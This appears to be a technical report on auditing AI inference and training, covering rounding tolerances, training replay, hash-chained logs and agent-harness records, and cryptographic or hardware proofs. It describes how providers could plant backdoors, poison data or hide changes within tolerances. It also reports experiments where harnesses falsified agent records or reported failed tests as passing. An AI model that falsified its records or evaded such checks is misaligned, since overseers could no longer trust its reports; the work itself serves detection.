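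This distinction hardly matters for the suspended user, because the probe read the last token of a prompt that the user wrote. The auditor needs evidence that the log contains what the user sent, but doesn't need evidence that the model generated that text. If the probe had read the model's reply instead, a matching hidden state would not show whether the model had written the words that triggered the alarm.

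### Deriving a tolerance from the arithmetic

The thresholds described so far come from measuring honest machines. An auditor can also calculate the largest possible rounding error. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) use both approaches in *TAO*, a system they presented at a conference in April 2026.

They start from the usual model of floating-point arithmetic, in which each operation returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most u. In FP32, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a machine adds n numbers x₁ to x_n one after another, the computed sum ŝ differs from the exact sum s by at most

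|ŝ − s| ≤ γ · Σ|x_i|, where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024, so if their absolute values add up to 1,000, the error can't exceed 0.24. The error gets that large only if all the rounding errors are in the same direction. They usually cancel in part, so Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic bound, which replaces γ with roughly 4u√(n − 1) and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For the same sum, this bound is 0.015, 16 times tighter.

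These bounds need no calibration set, but they assume that the hardware rounds to the nearest number. Badash and colleagues found that tensor cores cut off the extra digits instead. TAO's experiments avoided the problem by running in FP32 with the relevant tensor-core mode switched off. The bounds would need adjusting for the BF16 arithmetic that most language models use.

A worst-case bound carried through thousands of operations would be too wide to be useful, so TAO applies it to one operation at a time. If a challenger disputes a result, the provider divides the computation into parts and publishes hashes of each part's inputs and outputs. The challenger recomputes the parts and picks the earliest one whose output is too far off. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a single operation whose inputs they agree on. The models tested had 1,000 to 5,000 operations, and finding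 the disputed one took 11 to 13 rounds when each round halved the computation. The challenger's computation was equivalent to 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes.

To set the measured thresholds, the team ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU and recorded how much each operation's output differed between GPUs. They took the largest differences across inputs and GPUs and multiplied them by three as a safety margin.

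On Qwen3-8B, typical differences between GPUs were 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, while the calculated bounds were mostly 10⁻³ to 10⁻². The measured thresholds caused no disputes in honest runs on 1,000 inputs. Yao and colleagues simulated a provider that tampers with intermediate results to change the model's prediction. It never succeeded in 1,250 attempts per model under the measured thresholds. On Qwen3-8B, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts under the probabilistic version of the calculated bounds and up to 12.6% under the worst-case version.

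This is useful evidence on whether a provider could add up small allowances across many layers to change the final result. But 1,250 failed attempts don't rule out a success rate of about 0.2%, and a different method of tampering might do better. The simulated provider also had to overturn a prediction, which usually requires a substantial change in the logits. Suppressing an alarm that is only 0.002 above its threshold requires a much smaller change.

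### Can a tolerance stop a dishonest provider?

Badash and colleagues object that rules that ignore small differences, such as TOPLOC, have no formal guarantee. They write that such rules may work well in practice, but that nobody has shown they hold against a provider who deliberately hides a harmful change within the tolerance. A calibration set can't show this either, because it contains only honest runs. The auditor can use it to learn how often honest providers fail the test, but not how much a dishonest provider could change and still pass.

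Karvonen and colleagues agree that an exact comparison is simpler where both sides can use the same GPU, software and batch-invariant kernels. But they expect statistical checks to remain necessary, because real deployments mix GPU types and custom kernels, and customers may want to compare providers that have no setup in common.

Karvonen and colleagues also make an economic argument. A provider that secretly ran a cheaper model would still have to run the correct one to produce valid fingerprints, and would lose the savings. This argument is less convincing for replies, because the provider can compute the fingerprints of a finished text in one prefill, which costs less than generating it. The argument also applies only to providers that cheat to save money. A provider might instead want to justify one suspension, and if the score is close to the threshold, a change within the tolerance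 could be enough.

The objection by Badash and colleagues is therefore sound, but their method can't yet replace a tolerance because it hasn't run a complete model. TAO's calculated bounds are guaranteed but loose, while its tighter thresholds rely on measurements. Other systems have similar limits. *TensorCommitments* (2026) acknowledges that its checks don't cover a deviation within the tolerance or in a layer the auditor never selects. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs but also accepts faulty computation below a published limit.

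For routine checks, recomputing inference within a tolerance can catch the faults that matter to most customers, such as the wrong model, a hidden instruction or weights stored at lower precision. When a single score near a threshold decides what happens to a user, the auditor should get access to the same type of GPU the provider uses and narrow the tolerance as far as possible.

### What the disputed score shows

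To interpret the gap between 0.902 and 0.898, the auditor needs to know how much this probe's score varies between honest runs. Suppose the auditor takes 2,000 other prompts of similar length, computes each score on the provider's type of GPU with several batch sizes and again on the auditor's own machine, and finds that the two scores differ by less than 0.006 in 99% of cases. These figures are invented, but the auditor could measure the real ones this way.

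The gap of 0.004 is within this noise band, so the two values match. There is no sign in the log of a missing token, different weights or an edited score. But the alarm threshold of 0.900 is within 0.006 of both scores, so a machine running the computation correctly could have produced a score on either side of it. The table compares this case with two others.

| Logged score | Recomputed score | Difference | Value | Alarm |
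|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.902 | 0.898 | 0.004 | Match | Undecided |
| 0.950 | 0.946 | 0.004 | Match | Confirmed |
| 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.022 | Mismatch | Not confirmed |

The same difference of 0.004 is harmless when both scores are around 0.95, because rounding couldn't have changed the verdict. An auditor would need to investigate a difference of 0.022, starting with innocent causes such as an incomplete log.

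The noise band is an average over many prompts, and some prompts are less stable than others. Ong and colleagues suggest that a threshold may have to depend on the text. The auditor should therefore run the disputed prompt several times, with different batch sizes and on both types of GPU. If every run on the provider's type of GPU gave more than 0.900, the alarm would be repeatable on that hardware, although it might not occur with another configuration.

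Two more checks could make the match more convincing. The provider kept all 4,096 entries of the hidden state, so the auditor can measure the distance between the logged and recomputed hidden states and compare it with the distances for the calibration prompts. The auditor can also average the differences between logged and recomputed scores over many prompts to look for a systematic shift. If the differences for an honest provider have a standard deviation of 0.0023, which roughly fits the band of 0.006, their average over 400 independent prompts has a standard error of about 0.0001. A provider whose scores were consistently 0.003 too high would pass most individual checks but fail this one. The auditor would first have to subtract the average difference between the two types of GPU, since Karvonen and colleagues found small but consistent differences between types in some of their scores.

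The provider's machine may well have computed the logged score of 0.902, but the user still lost the account over a difference that rounding could have produced. The provider could avoid such cases by measuring the noise band in advance and having a person review any score within 0.006 of the threshold before suspending anyone.

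## Replaying training steps from checkpoints

So far the auditor has taken the weights as given. The hash in the log identifies the weights file that produced the score of 0.902, but it doesn't show how those weights were trained. If somebody had secretly trained the model to score one customer's attacks below the alarm threshold, every recomputed score would still match the log.

Testing the finished model may not reveal such tampering. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered the training of an image classifier so that it would mislabel ten chosen pictures. All ten attempts worked, while accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

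A model that keeps learning after deployment needs a training record even if nobody suspects tampering. Suppose the provider updates its model every hour from users' feedback, and the suspended user's prompt arrived just after update 4,212. To recompute the score, the auditor needs the weights produced by that update. The provider must either keep every version of the weights or save occasional checkpoints and log enough to repeat the updates between them.

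### What a training step depends on

In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the software calculates the loss and its gradient. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. An optimizer then uses the gradient to change the weights. A common one for language models, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight w:

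m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η(m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λw)

g is the weight's gradient, η is the learning rate, λ slowly shrinks the weights, and ε prevents division by zero. The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero.

An auditor who restores the weights but not m and v will get a different result. Suppose β₁ is 0.9 and a weight's gradient is −0.1. If m was 0.5, it becomes 0.44, and AdamW lowers the weight. If the auditor starts with m at zero, m becomes −0.01, and AdamW raises the weight (ignoring the λ term).

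*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys the ways a training step depends on more than the current weights and batch. In a running average with decay factor β, an old gradient's influence halves every ln 0.5 / ln β steps, or about 7 steps for β = 0.9. Other influences last longer. The order of the data matters because swapping two updates can change the resulting weights. Some systems also store old examples to train on again, and a model that learns continually may keep them across tasks.

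A checkpoint for replay must therefore contain much more than weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, describe step i as a function that takes the complete state S and the batch x and returns the next state:

(S_{i−1}, x_i) → S_i

A checkpoint's state includes the trained weights, the optimizer's m and v, the state of the random number generator, the step count, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. The auditor also needs the declared settings and the original copy of any weights that stay fixed during training.

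Saving this after every step is rarely practical. OPEN-1B, the replayable model from Donaghy and colleagues, has 1.61 billion weights. Each weight takes two bytes, and its m and v take four each, so one checkpoint is about 16 GB. Saving all 80,957 steps would take 1.3 petabytes, while saving every hundredth would take 13 terabytes. For the gradients, saving a hash is enough, because the auditor can recompute them.

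### Three earlier methods

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021. The provider saves intermediate weights and a list of the batches, and the auditor replays selected stretches of training, giving priority to those where the weights changed most. The replayed weights only need to be close to the saved ones, since the two machines may round differently. That tolerance is the weak point, because a provider can make small changes that stay within it and let them accumulate.

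Su and colleagues used their own version of the test to measure how much an attacker can change while staying within such a tolerance. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the attacker changed none of 100 targeted predictions when the test compared weights after every step, but all 100 when it compared them only every 2,000 steps. On an image classifier, the attacker changed 60% of the targeted predictions even when the test compared weights after every step.

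Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023. An auditor using this method confirms that the provider used the declared data by checking whether successive checkpoints remember recent examples unusually well, an effect that fades with further training. But *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can show every expected sign of the declared data and also have learned from undeclared data. Donaghy and colleagues have the same worry about both methods, because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behavior that a particular input triggers).

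In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh tried to remove the tolerance. The provider calculates with more digits than the result needs, rounds, and records which way it rounded in close cases. An auditor with a different GPU follows the record and gets the same bits. The auditor has to accept the provider's choice in those close cases, but the choice is always between two neighboring numbers. Storage is a bigger obstacle, because the provider has to record rounding decisions throughout the model even when it trains only a small part of it. Su and colleagues calculate that this takes over a thousand times as much storage as their own method.

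### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, in which a client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If they return the same model, the client accepts it. If not, a referee works out who is wrong without repeating the training:

1. The providers publish hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee looks for the first one on which they disagree.
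2. The providers rerun the stretch before it and publish hashes at closer intervals, until the referee has found the first step with different results.
3. Within that step, they publish hashes for each operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation whose outputs differ even though its inputs agree.
4. The referee runs that single operation and rejects any provider whose output was wrong.

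If each round halved the remaining range, 17 rounds would find one step among 80,957. TAO uses a similar search for inference but allows for rounding differences. Verde requires identical bits, because otherwise two honest providers with different GPUs would end up in a dispute. It therefore introduces RepOps, a library of operations that return the same bits on different hardware.

The procedure needs at least one honest provider. If all of them make the same undeclared change, their hashes match and no dispute starts. The procedure also requires training everything twice, which is a heavy burden for a company whose model takes months to train.

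### How OPEN-1B makes a cluster's step repeatable

OPEN-1B, which the company Gensyn published in September 2026, needs only one training run. Gensyn trained it on 48 H100 GPUs, and an outsider can repeat any step on a single machine, including an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. For the bits to match, the single machine has to use the same arithmetic and data as the cluster and add gradients in the same order.

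RepOps does arithmetic the same way on all hardware. It fixes the order of every sum, rounds each product before adding to it, and replaces subnormal numbers with zero. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. RepOps also makes CPUs multiply by a rounded value of 1/6, as NVIDIA's software does, because dividing by 6 directly can give a different last digit.

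The team defined a single numbered sequence of 4,097-token windows of training data, which depends only on the seed and the list of files. With R GPUs, window m goes to GPU m mod R. Window 60 therefore goes to GPU 12 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 4 in a cluster of 8, but it belongs to the same training step in both. An ordinary data loader may order the examples differently when the number of GPUs changes.

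The last problem is adding up the gradients. For most of the run, each GPU processed six small batches per step and added their gradients. Each machine then added the totals of its eight GPUs in numerical order. Finally, the six machines combined their results g₀ to g₅ in pairs:

((g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃)) + (g₄ + g₅)

To replay the step, one device does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and follows the same order of addition.

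For every step, Gensyn published a hash of the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state, and it published a full checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor loads a checkpoint, replays the following steps and compares the hashes. If the provider had added undeclared data at step 4,030, an auditor replaying from the step 4,000 checkpoint would see the hashes differ from step 4,030 until the next checkpoint, at step 4,100. An auditor who started from the step 4,100 checkpoint would find nothing wrong, because the later steps follow correctly from the altered weights.

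During training, engineering problems forced the team to restart from checkpoints and repeat some steps, and it used the hashes of those steps to validate the restarts. These checks ran on the original hardware, and the report gives no results from outside auditors. It also describes RepOps as proprietary, so an auditor should ask how much of the replay code outsiders can inspect. A successful audit would show that the model came from the declared data and recipe, but any bias in that data would still be in the model.

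### What reproducibility cost

OPEN-1B's recipe would have run five to seven times faster in ordinary PyTorch, the usual training software. The table gives training speed in tokens per second.

| Software | 8 GPUs | 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, BF16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, BF16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

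The comparison understates how much RepOps slows training, because the slower PyTorch version uses BF16 while OPEN-1B did most of its matrix multiplications in a faster 8-bit format. When both used BF16, RepOps was 12 times slower than PyTorch on 8 GPUs and 9 times slower on 48. The gap was smaller on 48 GPUs partly because the larger cluster's slow network affected PyTorch more than RepOps. On a faster network, the slowdown for a large run would probably be greater.

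Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the time on 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of this by computing the hashes on the GPUs instead of copying the data to the main processor.

The finished model is also worse than an ordinary one, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to reproducibility. The team trained the same architecture in PyTorch with BF16, using the same data in the same order. After 400 billion tokens, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 higher, so it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on (geometric) average. The two runs differed in both number format and software, and a full run with RepOps in BF16 would be needed to show how much each contributed. The 8-bit format is the more likely cause because it discards far more information, whereas changing the order of addition only produces different rounding errors of about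 the same size.

Reproducibility may still be partly responsible, though indirectly, because the team chose 8-bit training to compensate for how slow reproducible BF16 was. The slowness also limited how much the model could learn. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten benchmark tasks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, but OLMo had trained on ten times as many tokens.

### How many steps to check

On a single H100, replaying a typical step of OPEN-1B would take about 15 minutes and the whole run about 2.4 years, assuming one GPU runs at an eighth of the speed of eight. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to share the work. If 810 people with one H100 each replayed a different stretch between checkpoints, they would finish in about a day. Anyone can confirm a reported mismatch by replaying the same stretch, but a volunteer who falsely reports a match will go unnoticed unless somebody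 else repeats the work.

An auditor working alone has to choose steps at random. If the provider altered k of N steps and the auditor replays s of them, the chance of finding at least one altered step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table applies this to OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps.

| Altered steps | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
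| 1 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 250 | 60% | 95.5% |
| 810 (1% of the run) | 95% | over 99.9% |

Random checks are good at catching a provider who cheats often, for example by skipping work to save money. They are nearly useless against a single altered step, because the chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the auditor replays. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to replay 95% of the training.

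The middle row is relevant to backdoors because Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant one in language models of very different sizes. If a provider put one such document into each of 250 steps, 1,000 checks would probably find at least one of those steps. But all 250 documents could fit in a single step of OPEN-1B's main phase, which holds 1,152 sequences. A backdoor planted so abruptly might not survive the rest of the training.

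The calculation also assumes that the auditor can start right before any step. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the auditor has to replay about 50 steps on average to reach and check a randomly chosen one. Checking 300 steps by replaying three full stretches between checkpoints seems more efficient, and it works equally well if the altered steps are scattered at random. But a provider who expected this could pack all 810 altered steps into nine stretches, and three random stretches would include one of those nine only about 3% of the time.

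### Choosing checks from the training record

Xia and colleagues try to improve on random choice by looking for unusual steps. Their system, ReplayAudit, is for clients who pay a provider to fine-tune a model with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The provider records the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, and commits to the whole record before the auditor chooses what to check.

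The auditor scores each step by how far its loss change and weight change are from their medians, relative to the typical spread. About 80% of the checks go to the 15% of steps with the highest scores, and the rest are spread over all the others. A high score proves nothing by itself, and a dishonest provider can make up ordinary-looking numbers, so the auditor replays the chosen steps and compares the results bit for bit. This requires the same GPU type and software.

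In one test, the team fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false loss, a false weight change and a skipped update. The auditor randomly selected ten steps to replay. The first seven passed, but the eighth, step 35, failed because the recorded weight change was zero and the replay produced 0.085. The audit stopped there after 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

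How much the scores help depends on the type of cheating. In runs of 200 steps, the team altered five steps by using four times the agreed learning rate, and three of the five scored in the top 15%. The auditor then needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one altered step, compared with 74 when choosing purely at random. But when the team skipped updates instead, none of the skipped updates scored in the top 15% in two of three runs, and the auditor needed 92 checks, more than with random choice.

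On a smaller model, using the scores cut the time for a complete audit by 49% with five wrong learning rates and by 67% with ten, but increased it by 38% with five skipped updates. The team calculated the number of checks for each case from the positions of the faults, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A provider who had read the paper would presumably choose the kind of cheating that the scores miss, so some purely random checks are still necessary.

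### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG, the system by Su and colleagues, doesn't need matching GPUs because it allows for rounding differences, as proof-of-learning did, but it compares gradients rather than weights. The auditor replays a stretch of training, arrives at slightly different weights from the provider's, then computes the gradient at both sets of weights on the same batch and compares the two gradients entry by entry. Deviations can be easier to see in the gradients because steps such as capping large gradients can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights.

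A single overall distance could hide a large change in a few entries, so OVIG sorts the differences by size and sets a separate limit at each of about two dozen percentiles. The limits come from honest replays on ten types of GPU, multiplied by three as a safety margin.

The team tested OVIG on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator, using four shortcuts: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing with fewer digits than declared, and changing the input data. OVIG flagged every altered stretch of training and no unaltered ones. With a comparison after every step, the differences were typically hundreds to millions of times the limit, so these shortcuts were easy to detect.

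In a harder test, the attacker knew OVIG's limits and added as much of a malicious gradient as they allowed. Without any check, this attacker changed 86 of 100 targeted predictions by Qwen3-4B. Under OVIG's limits, the attacker changed none, even with 2,000 steps between comparisons. That is much better than the weight comparison's result, though a test of 100 targets can't rule out a success rate of a few percent. OVIG also doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state, and it can't detect a change that barely affects the gradient on the batch it checks. The limits may also need recalibrating for new data, since OVIG wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest stretches of training when the team reused limits from one dataset on another.

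Long stretches save a lot of storage. In a projected run of a million steps that trained 25 million of the model's parameters, saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced the evidence from 90.6 terabytes to 46.5 gigabytes (in binary units). Having five auditors each replay 5% of the stretches added 14.3% to the amount of computation.

But checking 5% means checking 25 stretches out of 500, so a provider who tampered with only one would escape detection 95% of the time. OVIG makes up for this with a deposit, about $490 in this example, which the provider loses after failing an audit. The deposit has to exceed what the provider could expect to gain by cheating. That gain is fairly easy to estimate when the provider wants to save on computing, and much harder when the provider wants to plant a backdoor.

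### A cheap record of every update

All these replays require the provider to show the auditor its data and checkpoints. Companies may refuse, and rival governments almost certainly would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests rerunning part of the declared work in a data center that all sides trust, but calls such a facility "a tall order".

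Liu and Sharma move the replay onto the provider's machines. Their software, Training Witnesses, runs alongside the training and produces a certificate that an outsider can check with little computation. For every update, it records hashes of the data and the optimizer state, and a compact sketch of the weights. To make the sketch, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result. The sketch at the end of one update has to match the one at the start of the next, which makes it hard to swap the weights between updates.

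After recording an update, the software randomly selects it for replay with a probability of 1%, so the provider can't know in advance which updates will be replayed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this process slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

A change to the weights could in principle leave the sketch unchanged, just as a change perpendicular to w leaves a probe score unchanged. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change would have to affect many weights, so comparing a few randomly chosen weights would probably reveal it. They also used an optimizer to search for harmful changes to a small model that the sketch would miss, but the sketch detected all the ones they report.

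The system almost always detected training data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. In these tests, the altered data was spread evenly over the run. Because the checks are random, a provider who altered only one update would have a 99% chance of avoiding a replay of it. The certificate can also show whether a particular text was in the recorded data, but this check compares hashes of short passages, so it would miss a paraphrase of a test question.

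The outsider also has to trust the software that does the replaying, which runs on a computer the provider controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the software's code to make it hard for the provider to alter it or extract its secret keys, and they describe this protection as an engineering assumption. Their formal proof relies on a stronger method, in which the software supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, but they replaced that method in the working system for speed.

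## Whether the log can be trusted and what the auditor may see

All these checks depend on a log that the provider writes. If the provider logs a prompt that the user never sent, an auditor can recompute every hidden state correctly and still reach a false conclusion about the user. Cryptography can expose a provider that rewrites an entry later, but detecting an entry that was false when written requires a witness, trusted hardware or a proof.

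### A chain of three entries

A hash chain ties each entry of a log to all the entries before it. Liu, who kept one for the small control networks, starts from a fixed value h₀ and computes

h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ entry_t)

where ‖ means writing one string after the other and H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. A toy version with small numbers shows how it behaves. Let h₀ be 17, and at each step multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry and keep the last three digits. The provider logs the suspended user's prompt (as the number 245), the probe score (902) and the suspension (1).

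| What the provider does | Entries | Hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Logs everything honestly | 245, 902, 1 | 364, 450, 151 |
| Changes the score afterwards | 245, 898, 1 | 364, 446, 123 |
| Logs a false prompt from the start | 300, 902, 1 | 419, 835, 846 |
| Never logs the prompt | 902, 1 | 021, 148 |

Suppose the honest provider gives the last hash, 151, to an outsider on the day of the suspension. If it later changes the score to 898, the last hash becomes 123 and the outsider notices. Without the outsider, the provider could edit an entry and recompute every hash after it. Two different logs with the same hash are easy to find with the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to find them with SHA-256. The check doesn't catch a provider that logged a false prompt from the start, because the hash it handed over and the auditor's own calculation would both be 846. A log that left out the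 prompt from the start would also pass, with 148.

The provider hands over the hash as a commitment, which fixes the data without revealing it. Short entries, however, can be guessed. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimals has only 1,001 possible values, so anybody could hash them all and see which one matches. *FlashProve-Next* prevents this by adding a random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing. It also arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, then pairs of hashes, and so on until one hash remains. The provider can then disclose a single entry and prove that it belongs to the log, while the other entries stay secret. With about a million entries, the proof needs 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

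Liu separates three proofs that people often treat as one. The hash chain shows that nobody edited the record after it was written. Replay shows that the simulated environment returns exactly the recorded states and rewards when restarted with the same seed and given the recorded actions. A provenance check traces each decision of a combined policy back to a rule and to the network that supplied the rule. Liu states that none of these proofs shows the recorder was honest, and that replaying actions doesn't recover the weights, gradients or random-number state that produced them. Liu did not test replay on different hardware.

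The details of such checks are easy to get wrong. Liu's first replay check compared only summary statistics, so it could have passed a record with individual errors. An early version of the chain also hashed a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two identical runs got different hashes.

A chain can record people's decisions as well as numbers. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident record that stores model versions and settings along with approvals, waivers and the names of those responsible. In the suspended user's case, it would show who set the alarm threshold at 0.900 and on what evidence, which recomputation cannot reveal.

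### Records that agent software writes about itself

The best evidence on how far an outsider can check a record comes from research on agents. An agent's harness, the software that drives it, passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the record of the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen keep no record that an outsider can check, and the other three keep a log that the framework itself writes, so an outsider still has to trust the framework.

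The team then ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks. Each harness ran each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three of the harnesses also ran each task twice with GPT-5.5, for a total of 364 runs. The harness wrote the record of each run, and the researchers added only the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end.

In 28 further runs, they gave one harness a hash chain and had it falsify each record while writing it. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in the other 14, and the chain verified all 28 records.

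Three language models and a panel of volunteers were asked to list the agent's steps, name the fault it was working on, and decide whether anyone had altered the record. To test whether they could detect alterations, the team removed, changed or added one item in 115 records. It refined its method until a strong model shown the original and the altered copy could not pick the altered one more often than chance.

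| Examiner | Named the fault | Called altered copies altered | Called clean copies altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers (majority) | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The examiners could usually identify the fault, but they couldn't tell whether the record was faithful. Gemini caught most alterations only because it flagged records indiscriminately. Missing replies were even harder to detect. When asked directly about the records from the harness that falsified them, Claude labeled 7 of the 14 with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged faithful records more often than incomplete ones.

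The models also overstated how often their evidence went beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on, and a mechanical rule identified who had written them. Only 16% to 22% of the citations were to text written outside the harness.

Keeping a second record helped far more than using a better reader. The researchers kept a ledger outside the harness that logged every message to and from the model, every process started and every file changed. A program compared this ledger with the harness's record to find what the record had left out or added. On the GPT-5.5 runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found a gap that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used harness SWE-agent had rejected a reply from the model, for example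 because it contained several tool calls, and had saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

The GPT-5.5 result is cleaner than the earlier DeepSeek result. On the DeepSeek runs, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, even with the exceptions the team had named beforehand. Adding more exceptions reduced this to one. When a model that knew the rules attempted 100 fabrications, the original check missed the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record. A stricter version, frozen before the second round of 50 attempts, caught them all.

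The ledger would prove little if the people running it could rewrite it, so the team retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. But those copies cover only messages. When the researchers built a harness that told the model a failed test had passed, the message log contained the same false result. The researchers could detect this in all 11 affected runs because the ledger had separately recorded that the test process ended in failure.

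Dai and colleagues tested only short programming tasks, with the provider as an outside witness. In the case of the suspended account, the provider is the party under suspicion. The user's own software could keep a copy of the prompt, which would expose a false first entry. But the hidden state and the score of 0.902 never leave the provider's servers, so nothing outside those servers can record them.

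### Tying the score to the computation

An independent recorder therefore establishes which messages passed, if all traffic goes through it and its operator is honest. It needs little storage. In *Hearsay*, the comparison needed a ledger about as large as the records themselves, although the form in which the team stored it was 2.8 times the size of the records. The auditor still has to recompute the score from the confirmed prompt.

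A trusted execution environment prevents even the machine's owner from accessing a program's memory. In hardware attestation, the chip uses a key from the manufacturer to sign a hash of the software it has loaded, and an outsider checks the signature. If that software also verifies the hashes of the weights and the probe, and signs each score, its signature links the score of 0.902 to those weights and that probe. The software would still sign the score of a prompt that the provider had made up, unless the user's software signs the prompt first. Attestation also does not show that the code is free of bugs.

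The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* lists the things to be trusted as the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks through side channels such as timing. It also notes that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

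Attestation need not slow a busy server much. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a throughput loss of 1% to 3% on B200 GPUs with careful configuration, and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work at Confidential.ai, so independent measurements would be useful. On the older H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a loss of 4% to 8%, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200, where small batches slow down most because data needs extra copying between protected and ordinary memory.

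A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider commits to the weights, runs the model and produces a string that an outsider can check without repeating the computation. In a zero-knowledge proof, the string reveals nothing except that the claim is true, so the weights can stay secret.

Such proofs used to be very slow. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues quoted 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a large improvement and describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The times in the table come from different GPUs and cover different claims, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

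| System | Reported by | Model | What a proof covers | Proving time | Meant to hide the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Karvonen and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | One forward pass | 803 s | Yes |
| Sable | Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve | Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | By default, one token after a 1,024-token window | About 9 s on average, in batches of 24 | Yes |
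| FlashProve-Next | *FlashProve-Next* | Qwen3-0.6B | Random samples of one response's computation | 450 s | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as to perform it, and a proof covering 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. That is affordable for settling a dispute but expensive if every request needs a proof. Sable's proofs reveal some internal values, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve avoids this leak, but according to *FlashProve-Next*, a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as prefill on a server with eight H100s.

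Sable and FlashProve prove the computation of an integer version of the model, in which rounding follows fixed rules. If the provider served that version, the gap between 0.902 and 0.898 would disappear, because every correctly working machine would compute the same score. The integer version loses some accuracy. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the BF16 model on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, although benchmark scores for its versions of two Qwen3 models changed by at most 1.7 points. If the provider serves the BF16 model but proves the integer one, the proof covers a different computation from the one that produced the logged score.

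*FlashProve-Next* works on the floating-point computation that the server actually ran, and checks random parts of it against limits on rounding error. By default, it can accept a response even if just under half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that share to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. The system explicitly doesn't protect against small changes by a provider that has already done the full computation, and nudging one score over 0.900 is such a change. The proof that its newest version hides everything it should is also unfinished.

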